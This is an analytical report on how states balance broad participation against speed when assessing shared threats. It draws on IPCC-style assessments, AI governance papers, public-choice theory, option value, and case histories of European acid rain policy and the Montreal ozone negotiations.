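# Broad participation or fast action: how states assess a shared threat and decide what to do about it

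## What the trade-off is and how it can be tested

An international assessment is an organized review of what researchers know about a risk, written to inform governments. States usually want one when a threat crosses borders. Acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer and climate change all led to assessments, as has advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. The best known are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988. The designers of an assessment, or of any agreement that may follow it, must decide how many governments to include and what to let them do. Including more governments may make the result harder to reject, but it also takes time and gives those that prefer not to act more chances to delay the rest.

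Two papers on AI governance describe the trade-off in general terms. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on an expert workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with an Oxford research group. They conclude that worldwide political support depends on including many kinds of participants, but that wider inclusion reduces speed and clarity of purpose. Since they doubt that any one body can combine broad support with speed and clarity, they propose two parallel AI reports, one with United Nations members deeply involved and one under independent scientists. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, apply similar reasoning to rules. They write that broad membership matters where states need a lasting consensus, but that urgent risks may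 at first need a small group of like-minded states that agrees on findings or rules without waiting for the rest. Such a group decides more easily but may then find it harder to enlist the countries it left out.

How much the lost time matters depends on the threat. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls time the biggest challenge. It says the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level systems within three years.

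These expectations come from expert discussion and analogies with existing institutions. But a small group can quarrel for years, and outsiders may copy its rules without resentment if the rules suit them. Ho and colleagues point out that many states apply international standards against money laundering without being full members of the body that writes them, because they think the standards serve their interests.

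### Supplying, approving and deciding

One difficulty is that "participation" can mean supplying evidence, approving the text of the findings, or deciding the policy. Many actors may take part in one of these tasks and few in another, and there is no reason to think that an extra participant adds the same amount of time to each.

The IPCC involves many governments in approving its reports. Scientists write the long reports from published research; Ho and colleagues count 234 authors from 66 states for one recent assessment, working from 14,000 papers. Representatives of 195 governments then approve a short version, the summary for policymakers, line by line. They work by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. Every change must agree with the longer report, so a government can press for a softer sentence but cannot insert a finding that the scientists never made.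 The IPCC aims to inform policy without prescribing it, so others decide what to do.

Governments have a different arrangement for radiation science. They send data to the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, commission reports from it and review its drafts, but they do not approve the final reports. Thirty-one countries have seats on the committee. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some of the standing that government approval would. Pouget and colleagues doubt this would work as well for AI. The committee studies a fairly stable field and avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology, so governments have less reason to fight over the wording of its reports.

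IPBES, the body that assesses biodiversity, takes an intermediate approach. Its member states help choose the questions and the outline before the work starts, so they can influence the findings before drafting begins. They later approve the summary, in less detail than IPCC member states do. For AI, the arrangement so far gives scientists more control. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the advisers gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content.

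These differences bear on the claim about speed. A hundred countries can send in data at the same time, but if they must all accept the same sentence, they have to hear one another out and can move only as fast as the slowest or most stubborn country. Pouget and colleagues' estimate of five to seven years for the whole IPCC process is a poor measure of how much time broad approval adds, because it includes the scientists' work, much of which would take years even if no government ever saw the draft.

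### Why governments may trust findings they helped to write

If government approval slows an assessment, it should bring some benefit that justifies the delay. The usual argument for such a benefit comes from research on how scientific advice reaches decision makers. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. It found that people act on advice only if it has three qualities.

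They explain salience, credibility and legitimacy by starting with one scientist and one official. The scientist has to answer a question that the official faces. This is salience, or relevance to policy. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must decide whom to believe. That decision depends on credibility, the belief that findings are scientifically sound. If more officials with different interests are involved, each will want to know whether the process was fair to people in their position: who took part, who chose them, and whose concerns were heard. Legitimacy, the belief among those affected that a body has the right to make its findings or rules, depends on that judgment.

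Cash and colleagues hold that each of the three qualities has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them is likely to fail however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance because it addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC had rigorous peer review but ran into trouble over legitimacy when participants from developing countries began to ask why so few scientists from those countries were involved. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the article that followed the working paper, keeps the central point that the three qualities have to increase together.

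Several mechanisms could make a government trust a text it helped to write. It has seen its concerns raised and can check how they were handled. Officials often cannot judge the science themselves, so they look at who took part and which organizations supported the work, and a familiar name from their own country helps. Cash and colleagues also speak of "ownership" of the process, which grows as participation widens. Pouget and colleagues stress that the officials who negotiate a report also take part in other international forums and in domestic policy making, and bring its conclusions with them.

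The clearest comparison in the fieldwork is between southwest Nebraska and several water districts in Texas. In Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer under their land, federal and university scientists built it, and local officials acted as go-betweens. The participants came to treat the results as sound and fair. The Texas districts had also concluded that they needed to limit pumping, but they had no close ties to such scientists, and in the late 1990s they still lacked information that would persuade their constituents. This supports the idea that people trust an assessment more when they help shape it, but the result may not hold for 195 governments with rival interests and no common legislature. The Texas districts also had no such model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having one from the effect of helping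 to make it.

Participation can also do harm. If officials are too closely involved in the drafting, outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science, and the assessment then loses credibility even as it gains legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues mention an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for striking the balance.

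### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) gave the classic account of the trade-off, writing about citizens. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, they asked how many members of a group a rational member would want to require to agree before the group can act. The answer depends on two costs.

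One is the external cost, which is what a member expects to lose when others make decisions against his interest. It is highest when any single member can commit the whole group. In their example, any resident of a town can order street repairs at all taxpayers' expense. Everybody does, so the town spends far too much on roads. The expected loss shrinks as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree, since nobody will knowingly consent to his own harm.

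The other is the cost of deciding, which rises with the number who must agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. As long as the group can do without any particular member, someone who demands exorbitant terms gains nothing, because the others can turn to somebody else. Once every member's consent is necessary, each can gain by holding out, because the others have no substitute. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

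Invented numbers show how that point moves. Let n be the number of states that must all agree. Suppose each additional state adds a to the harm from delay, while the harm from overruling or ignoring others shrinks as b/n. The total harm, a·n + b/n, is lowest where its slope, a − b/n², is zero, which happens at n = √(b/a). The table uses b = 200 and two values of a.

| States that must agree (n) | Cost of overruling others (200/n) | Total cost if a = 2 | Total cost if a = 8 |
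|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 116 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 170 |
| 50 | 4 | 104 | 404 |

The best size is 10 when a = 2 and 5 when a = 8, so quadrupling the weight of delay halves the best size. Quadrupling b, the weight of being overruled, doubles it. The total changes little near its lowest point (at a = 2, it is 41 for a group of 8 and just under 41 for a group of 12), so a designer who is slightly wrong about the size loses little. The formula can also be applied to the three roles separately. If each state that only supplies evidence adds 0.5 to the total through delay instead of 2, and b stays the same, the best number of suppliers is 20. An assessment can therefore have many suppliers and few approvers without being inconsistent.

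The formula is much too smooth for real diplomacy, where one holdout can take more effort to bring in than fifty willing partners. The lowest point also may not lie in the middle. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) describes cases in which the best arrangement is unanimity or no collective decision, and others in which several majorities are equally good.

Buchanan and Tullock make two further points that matter more when the members are states. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they distinguish the size of a group from the share of it that must agree. Getting all of 100 states to consent is harder than getting any 100 out of 195, because in the larger body other states can replace a stubborn one. The difficulty that seems to come from broad membership may therefore come from the consensus rule. They also explain that like-minded groups decide quickly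 because members who know each other's tastes have less to gain from stubborn bargaining. Deeply divided communities are in the worst position, since near-unanimity is too hard for them to reach and their members are too afraid of one another to accept anything less. Many international negotiations seem to fit that description.

The original theory also assumes that members choose the rule before they know who will end up on the winning side, but states that face a small group already know they are outside it. Insiders are harmed by delay but hardly at all by being overruled, so they will tend to prefer a smaller group than outsiders would choose. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the group as long as the harm that spills over from those outside exceeds the added effort of reaching agreement with them. For a pollutant that drifts across borders, this is a strong argument for inviting the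 heaviest polluters, who are often the least willing to agree.

### When waiting for evidence makes sense

Delay can give a government time to learn, a benefit which that arithmetic leaves out, so a government that asks for more research before it acts may be quite right. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is irreversible, and the owner learns the true benefits only in the second period.

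Here θ is the unknown, B(0, θ) is the later benefit if the land is still wild, and B(1, θ) is the later benefit if the owner has developed it. An owner who waits, learns θ and then takes the better course can expect E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}], where E is the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who fixes the later choice in advance can expect only max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}, which is never larger. The difference is the value of waiting, or quasi-option value.

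The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook of cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner deciding whether to keep or clear a forest. If the forest turns out to hold something precious, keeping it is worth 320 and clearing it later is worth 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, keeping it is worth only 60, while clearing it later is still worth 140. At even odds, an owner who waits to learn which is true and then chooses gets 230 on average, while one who commits today to keeping the forest forever gets 190. The extra 40 comes entirely from learning, and Fisher says explicitly that without learning there would be nothing to gain from postponing.

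This reasoning is easy to misapply. In the forest example, waiting prevents harm because it leaves the trees standing, but pollution continues while governments wait for evidence about a pollutant. The OECD chapter finds two irreversibilities in climate policy. Unrecoverable spending on controls favors waiting, while irreversible warming favors acting sooner.

Another invented case shows when waiting is better than acting at once. A rule has an unrecoverable cost of 60. If governments never act, the threat will do either 160 of damage or none, at even odds, so acting now (a loss of 60) beats never acting (an average loss of 80). Suppose a year of study would reveal whether the threat is real, but a real threat would do damage d during that year. Governments that wait have an even chance of losing nothing or losing 60 + d. Their average loss is (60 + d)/2, which is less than 60 only if d is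 below 60, so they should wait if d is 20 but act at once if d is 100. If the study settles nothing and they adopt the rule a year late anyway, waiting was a mistake at any positive d. Waiting is therefore rational when the harm in the meantime is small or reversible and learning is fast.

With AI, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. States have had a general answer on paper since the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its Principle 15 rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But a reluctant government can still delay by disputing that a measure is cost-effective instead of disputing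 the science.

It is harder to tell when a state that defers a policy would refuse it in any case. A state defers a policy when it puts it off on the ground that evidence or agreement is still incomplete, and that reason may or may not be sincere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries used calls for more research to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped to run such a campaign and came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because waiting is sometimes the better choice. A state that is willing to accept a policy may also profess doubt to get better terms. In Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining, each party hides how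 much it wants the deal for this reason. Professing doubt about the evidence is a convenient way to do so.

A state's conduct gives some clues about whether it is really waiting to learn. If it is, it can say what finding would change its mind, helps pay for the research, and acts when the finding arrives. It should also accept measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules on how they do it, such as duties to register AI systems, assess their risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing the limits, but it makes reporting more urgent. A government that cites a lack of evidence while blocking efforts to gather it is probably not waiting to learn.

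### Four questions for each case

This report compares seven cases: acid rain, the ozone layer, climate change, money laundering, the International AI Safety Report, the new UN scientific panel on AI, and the small groups of states that work on AI among themselves. The same questions apply to each.

Researchers need to identify separately who supplied the evidence, who approved the findings and who decided the policy. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a process was slow because many states took part or because all of those states had a veto over the text.

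The number of months each step took depends on where the count starts. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* gives "nearly a decade" for the IPCC, counting from a meeting of scientists at Villach, Austria, in 1980. Counting from the second Villach meeting, in 1985, gives about three years. Speed also has to be measured together with depth, because governments can agree quickly on a text that requires nothing of them. Depth is how far an agreement requires states to change what they would have done anyway.

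One test is to look at how states that cited missing evidence as a reason to delay acted once the evidence came in. A state that changed course was plausibly waiting to learn, while one that raised a new objection probably was not, although new evidence can raise honest new doubts.

If Cash and colleagues are right, states that helped produce the findings should reject them less often than states that only received them. If Ho and colleagues are right, states left out at the start should be slow to join. Seven cases cannot settle either point, because states did not choose their procedures at random. They may have acted in small groups in the cases where the remedy was cheap and outsiders had little reason to object.

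## Acid rain: more research as a reason to wait, and ten states that did not

Power stations and factories that burn coal and oil emit sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into acids, which fall in rain and mist or settle as dry matter. Limestone in the ground neutralizes the acid, but the thin soils over granite in southern Scandinavia contain little limestone. Lakes there turned acidic, which killed fish eggs and fry. The acid also washed metals out of the soil, and these metals poisoned adult fish. Sir Hugh Rossi, chairman of the House of Commons environment committee, told the British Parliament that some 4,000 Swedish lakes had lost all their fish (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1985).

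Much of the sulfur came from abroad. Britain was the largest emitter in Europe outside the Soviet Union, and its industry had built tall chimneys that cleared the local air by sending the smoke higher. Rossi said 70% of British sulfur dioxide left the country. Cutting British emissions would therefore cost the country's electricity customers money and save fish mainly in Norway and Sweden.

### A convention without numbers

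The Nordic countries raised the problem of acid rain at a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972 and got little support. The Cold War later helped them. In 1975 the two blocs promised in the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on European security, to cooperate on the environment, among other things. The Soviet Union then proposed a high-level environmental conference, which several Western governments dismissed as propaganda. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects the memories of people who took part in what followed. In it, the Soviet negotiator Valentin Sokolovsky recalls that his side looked for a subject the West could not easily refuse and settled on acid rain. Soviet scientists had also calculated that the European part of their country received several times more acid from the west than it sent there.

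In early 1978 Norway's environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, visited the Soviet Union, and the two governments agreed that Norway would put the proposal forward. The British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all, while France and West Germany said that few countries cared about it. The Nordic delegations wanted firm cuts but did not get them, and broad participation produced a treaty that required very little of its members. The convention on long-range air pollution, which UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, dates to 13 November 1979, committed states only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" such pollution. Sokolovsky counts 34 governments and the European Economic Community (EEC) as signatories, though UNECE's *Protecting the Air We Breathe* (2019) gives 32 countries.

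### Tables of who pollutes whom

The convention took over a shared monitoring program, EMEP, whose steering body of national experts had first met in August 1977. EMEP's best-known product is a table with a column for each country that emits sulfur and a row for each country that receives it. Modelers use figures on how much each country emits and where, along with a computer simulation of the winds, to estimate where each country's sulfur lands. They check the results against measurements from stations in the member countries. In the early years the stations' laboratories often reported late or incompletely, and their results became comparable only after EMEP had tested the laboratories against one another.

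The table for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint, shows why such figures matter in a negotiation. About 74,300 tonnes of sulfur fell on Norway that year, of which Britain had emitted 13,300 tonnes and Norway only 3,700. Less than a quarter of the sulfur Britain emitted fell on Britain. EMEP's first results, at the end of 1978, were much rougher, but they supported the Nordic case, and Sokolovsky says they put the British delegation "in a corner".

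Soviet secrecy nearly prevented all this. The model needed emissions for each square of a grid, and those figures would have shown where Soviet industry was. A second modeling center, in Moscow, solved the problem by calculating how much sulfur crossed each 150-kilometer segment of the western Soviet border and passing on those flows and a national total. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that the two centers' results were comparable.

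Governments supplied data only partly out of concern for lakes. Moscow wanted its conference, and Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, thinks most Western governments agreed because the environment was a safe subject on which the blocs could keep talking. Governments also gave up little by contributing to the tables, because the tables assigned no duties to anyone.

Technical experts and diplomats disagreed over who should approve the findings. UN custom required reports to be translated into English, French and Russian before delegations discussed and approved them, and diplomats came to the meetings to follow the politics. The experts thought this process wasted time, and after several confrontations with the diplomats they won the right to accept conclusions in English only. From then on, many countries supplied evidence, technical experts settled the text, and governments still decided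 policy.

### Britain and the United States ask for more research

By 1984 ministers accepted that British sulfur reached Scandinavia, but they now argued that nobody knew what cutting emissions would achieve. William Waldegrave, a junior environment minister, told Parliament in April that "the first need" was for research on which to base decisions (Hansard, 1984).

The main research project was a five-year study of acid freshwater by the Royal Society and the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science. According to Hansard (1986), the National Coal Board and the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) paid for it. The CEGB, a state company, had an obvious interest in the results because its power stations emitted over half of Britain's sulfur dioxide. But the research questions were good ones, including how a given cut in sulfur would affect the water and fish of southern Scandinavia.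 The CEGB was also spending about £50 million over three years to develop cleaner combustion and other controls.

A May 1984 briefing for the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, shows what the government already knew. Robin Nicholson, the Cabinet Office's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984) to prepare her for a meeting with scientists, among them the CEGB's chairman. He guessed that she would come away thinking that the damage to lakes was "fairly well understood" and that the long-term solution was to reduce emissions from power stations and vehicles. He called the damage to forests "poorly understood".

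Another reason to wait was that it would save money, whatever the research found. The slides for the same meeting put the cost of fitting power stations for a 30% cut at £600 million if the deadline was 1995 and £300 million if it was 2000. The later deadline also reduced the yearly cost from £140 million to £60 million. By January 1985 the government's official aim was a 30% cut by the end of the 1990s.

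Rossi's committee, with members from three parties, had agreed unanimously that Britain should act at once. The government accepted 19 of the committee's 21 recommendations, including those for research and monitoring, but refused to commit to a 30% cut by 1993 or to support an EEC proposal for 60% by 1995. Waldegrave told the House that it was "right to wait to see what we are likely to get for our money". British emissions had already fallen by 40% from their peak, yet conditions in southern Norway seemed to have worsened, so it was reasonable for him to ask why before spending more.

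That argument would be more convincing if the government had been collecting evidence all along. According to Hansard, Rossi complained that large parts of Britain had no air monitoring and that the state's building research institute had not studied the corrosion of buildings for two decades. In October 1984 another Conservative member, Mr. Forman, suggested fitting some power stations with control equipment as a trial while the research went on. This would have given ministers some evidence of what they would get for their money. Waldegrave replied that a royal commission had recommended this too and would get a reply, and then turned to Britain's past reductions (Hansard, 1984).

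Britain did not wait for the results before acting. Longhurst, Heath and Gibbs, in *Acid dispersion abatement*, date the national program of flue-gas desulfurization, which washes the sulfur out of chimney gases, to 1986, and the academies were still at work in April of that year. Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, attributes the end of British resistance to the government's defeat of the coal miners' union, which left it free to reorganize the energy industry. He was hardly neutral, but his explanation fits the dates better than the idea that ministers had been waiting for the academies.

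The American case is harder to interpret. At the start of the 1980s, the United States began a ten-year research program, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), to confirm and extend what scientists had found. Hans Martin, who advised the Canadian government, recalls that joint Canadian and American reports had already confirmed the seriousness of the problem by February 1983. Canada pressed for cuts based on that joint work but got none. The Reagan administration also opposed the Nordic proposal for a 30% cut. The United States did not pass a law to cut sulfur dioxide until 1990, under another president. The law was meant to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons, to 40% below the 1980 level.

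American policy stayed the same for about as long as NAPAP was meant to run. A ten-year research program allows a government that is unwilling to act to say truthfully, for a decade, that the research is unfinished. But the timing does not show that NAPAP was a pretext, or that its research produced the law, since the government had also changed.

### Ten states in Ottawa

In June 1983, at the first meeting of the convention's governing body, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every member cut its sulfur emissions by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. Britain and the United States objected that there was no scientific basis for choosing 30%. Björkbom, who was on the other side, concedes that they were right. The members could not agree on a figure.

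West Germany, which had resisted a convention in 1979, had changed sides by then, after finding in 1982 that its own forests were dying. The share of damaged forest rose from 8% that year to 50% in 1984, according to figures that a Labour member quoted in the British debate. *Waldsterben*, or forest death, became a national scandal. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a survey of national policies from the period, found that governments responded in proportion to the damage they suffered at home. The German case counts against the idea that better evidence leads to action. Most governments ignored the damage to Scandinavian lakes, although scientists understood it fairly well. The German government decided to cut sulfur while scientists were still arguing over what was killing the country's trees, with ozone from vehicle exhaust a leading suspect.

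Canada hoped to draw in the United States and did not want to wait for a consensus. In March 1984 it invited ministers from nine West European countries to Ottawa, where the ten states pledged the 30% cut among themselves. They were Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. (Sliggers and Kakebeeke list Britain in place of Finland, which must be a slip, because British ministers were still refusing to join the following January.)

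The "30% club" grew quickly. Nicholson counted twelve members in May 1984, and Rossi mentioned about twenty in January 1985. In Helsinki on 8 July 1985, 21 states (19 according to one chapter of *Clearing the Air*) signed a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that made the cut binding. The United States, Britain and Poland did not sign.

Ho and colleagues expect a small group to have trouble enlisting the countries it left out. The Soviet Union, however, wanted to join and complained that nobody had invited it to Ottawa. It had reason to join because it was replacing coal and oil with gas and already planned to cut sulfur by at least 43% in its European territory. The protocol also let a state reduce the sulfur that crossed its borders instead of its total emissions, which protected Soviet secrets. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet Union also hoped a friendly gesture on acid rain would appeal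 to Germans who opposed the new missiles NATO was about to station in West Germany.

A simple calculation helped the 30% target win wider support. Dieter Jost, a German negotiator, recalls that it convinced officials in one afternoon and evening at a conference in Munich in June 1984. Desulfurization removed 80 to 95% of the sulfur dioxide from a power station's gases, so fitting it to all power stations would lower national emissions by 30% in most countries. The calculation showed that existing technology could meet the target, but it did not consider how much acid lakes could take without damage.

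### Whether the pledge changed anything

European emissions of sulfur dioxide from sources on land have fallen by nearly 90% since 1980, according to AirClim, an environmental group. By 1993 every party to the Helsinki Protocol had met the 30% target, and together they had cut emissions by more than half. But several countries outside the protocol made comparable cuts. Many governments had chosen nuclear power or natural gas long before, because of cost and energy security, and many of the worst polluters in the east closed when communist industry collapsed.

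A simple comparison of members with non-members is therefore worth little. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, use the Helsinki Protocol to explain why. Joining was voluntary, and the states that joined may have been the ones that would have cut emissions anyway. Good data on environmental quality over time are scarce, and many things besides policy affect emissions. Earlier studies credited the protocol with extra cuts, and Ringquist and Kostadinova criticize them for treating membership as if it were random. The Soviet Union clearly illustrates this problem, since it was already planning a larger cut when it joined.

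*A Tale of Two Collectives* (Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent, 1997) models how much each government would want to reduce emissions, allowing for voluntary cuts, cuts required by a treaty, and how far the pollutant spreads. When tested on 25 European countries, the model worked well for sulfur and less well for nitrogen oxides, which a second protocol covered from 1988. The good fit for sulfur suggests that national interests help to explain the pattern of cuts, but it does not show how large the cuts would have been without a protocol.

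The argument that the pledge had an effect rests on shame. Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, calls the mechanism "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display running totals at racetracks and charity drives. Public pledges put pressure on governments that have not made them. There are traces of this in the record. The Netherlands had long insisted on credit for cuts it made before 1980, but before it could come to Ottawa it had to show that it could meet the common target. In the British debate of 1985, members of the governing party urged ministers to join because of the anger in Scandinavia, and one remembered a lunch where the Swedes sang a song against the CEGB. The government did not join, but it had adopted the same 30% cut as its own aim, with a later date.

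All this makes a modest effect plausible. The pledge probably led some hesitant governments to act sooner and made it harder to back out, but it is unlikely to explain most of the fall in emissions.

### A different cut for each state

Equal percentage cuts were easy to agree on and check, but they were wasteful. A tonne of sulfur does more harm on Norwegian granite than on limestone, and some countries can remove a tonne much more cheaply than others. IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says negotiators understood this as early as 1979. In 1983 it began work on RAINS, a computer model that scientists from both blocs built together. From 1990 governments used RAINS and two rival models to negotiate a second sulfur protocol.

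RAINS starts from EMEP's tables. If country i emits E_i and a share t_ij lands in square j of the map, then the sulfur arriving in that square is D_j = Σ t_ij·E_i, summed over all countries. Each square also has a critical load, the highest yearly amount at which long-term harm to nature is unlikely. National experts supplied the data for these loads, and a Dutch institute compiled them into one map. RAINS then searches for the set of national emissions that keeps every square at or below its target at the lowest total cost.

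Setting targets was the hard part, because no feasible policy could bring every square down to its critical load. Negotiators first invited each government to name a target for its own territory, but some never did, and a strict target in one country meant large costs for its neighbors. They then took up a Norwegian suggestion to close the gap between sulfur deposition and critical load by the same share everywhere, and used 60%. If a square received 10 units of sulfur and could bear 5, the excess was 5, so closing 60% of the gap meant removing 3 units and the target was 7. The cuts needed to meet these targets differed from country to country.

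One of the RAINS results became the starting point for the final negotiations, and governments signed the protocol in Oslo in 1994. The modelers estimate that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with achieving the same protection through equal cuts in every country. They also admit that few people outside their group understand the model in detail, so governments have to trust it. Trusting it was easier because the governments' own experts had supplied much of the data.

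The better-designed treaty took longer to negotiate.

| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Convention: Soviet-Norwegian talks (1978) to signature (November 1979) | 34 governments and the EEC | Under 2 years |
| Convention: signature to entry into force (March 1983) | Ratifying states | 40 months |
| Nordic proposal (June 1983) to Ottawa pledge (March 1984) | 10 states | 9 months |
| Ottawa pledge to Helsinki Protocol (July 1985) | 21 states | 16 months |
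| Helsinki Protocol: signature to entry into force (September 1987) | Ratifying states | 26 months |
| Oslo Protocol: start of negotiations (1990) to signature (1994) | Parties to the convention | About 4 years |

The small group was the fastest, but it already had a proposal and a convention to work under. For both of the first two treaties, ratification took longer than negotiation, if Helsinki's negotiation is counted from Ottawa, and having fewer negotiating states would not have changed how long parliaments took. The four years before Oslo also secured Britain's support, which the Ottawa pledge had not. Britain had refused an equal 30% cut on the ground that science did not support it, but it backed a protocol that asked for larger reductions where they would do the most good.

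## The ozone layer: a treaty among a few that every state later joined

Governments in the ozone talks had to decide on cuts before anyone had measured a loss of ozone over the places where most people live, whereas lakes had already lost their fish by the time of the acid rain talks. Ozone, a form of oxygen, makes up a thin layer between about 10 and 50 kilometers up that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. If the layer thins, more people get skin cancer and cataracts, and crops and marine life suffer. The main chemicals that destroy it are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics, and halons, which they put in fire extinguishers. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so negotiators had no use for a table of who pollutes whom, like EMEP's for sulfur.

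### From a hypothesis to a treaty

CFCs seemed ideal because they are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic and hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. A year earlier, other researchers had proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere would start a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades.

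The United States, which then accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, acted on the hypothesis. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that American consumers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, and that in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Most members of the European Economic Community (EEC) thought the science too weak to justify the cost, and they listened closely to producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, the former chief American negotiator Benedick (2005) says that company executives often served on official European delegations, and that his team once found an official EEC instruction drafted on a French producer's letterhead.

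International talks on controls began in 1981. From 1983 the United States wanted other countries to copy its spray-can ban, a step that would have cost Americans almost nothing, while the EEC preferred to limit production capacity. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 contained no controls. According to LegaCarta's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, its parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". The convention also set out how they could add protocols later.

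Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result was so hard to believe. Satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers discarded readings so far below what the models predicted. Benedick, who was Britain's opponent in the talks, says the British government, which still opposed controls, then stopped paying for the Antarctic mission for "obvious political motives". He says American chemical manufacturers made up the money because they wanted the question settled. If he is right, Britain was making evidence harder to collect while citing a lack of it.

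An international assessment was already under way. In 1984 NASA, the US space agency, and its sister agency for oceans and the atmosphere had started a review with the World Meteorological Organization and other partners, among them the European Commission and the German research ministry. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year under American leadership and filled nearly 1,100 pages. They concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Benedick considers a shared body of data like this the precondition for any deal between governments that had started so far apart. (In 1987 he proposed a similar body for climate change, a year before governments founded the IPCC.)

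American industry changed its position the same year. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 CFC producers and users accepted international controls. In October DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said substitutes could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Formal negotiations on a protocol opened in December.

Some officials in the Reagan administration still tried to weaken the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. A cost-benefit analysis helped to defeat them. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) urged officials to consider the economic benefits and costs. According to the copy at the National Security Archive, a freeze followed by a 20% cut in CFCs would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive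 or born by 2075, and a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. Five days later a paper for the Domestic Policy Council (1987) called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous", and the president eventually supported strong controls.

The final meeting opened in Montreal on 8 September 1987. The United States had asked for a 95% cut and the EEC for a freeze. They settled on cutting CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and freezing halons.

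The science was far from settled when governments signed on 16 September. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Governments acted on a forecast, supported by the 1986 assessment, of what would happen if CFC use kept growing.

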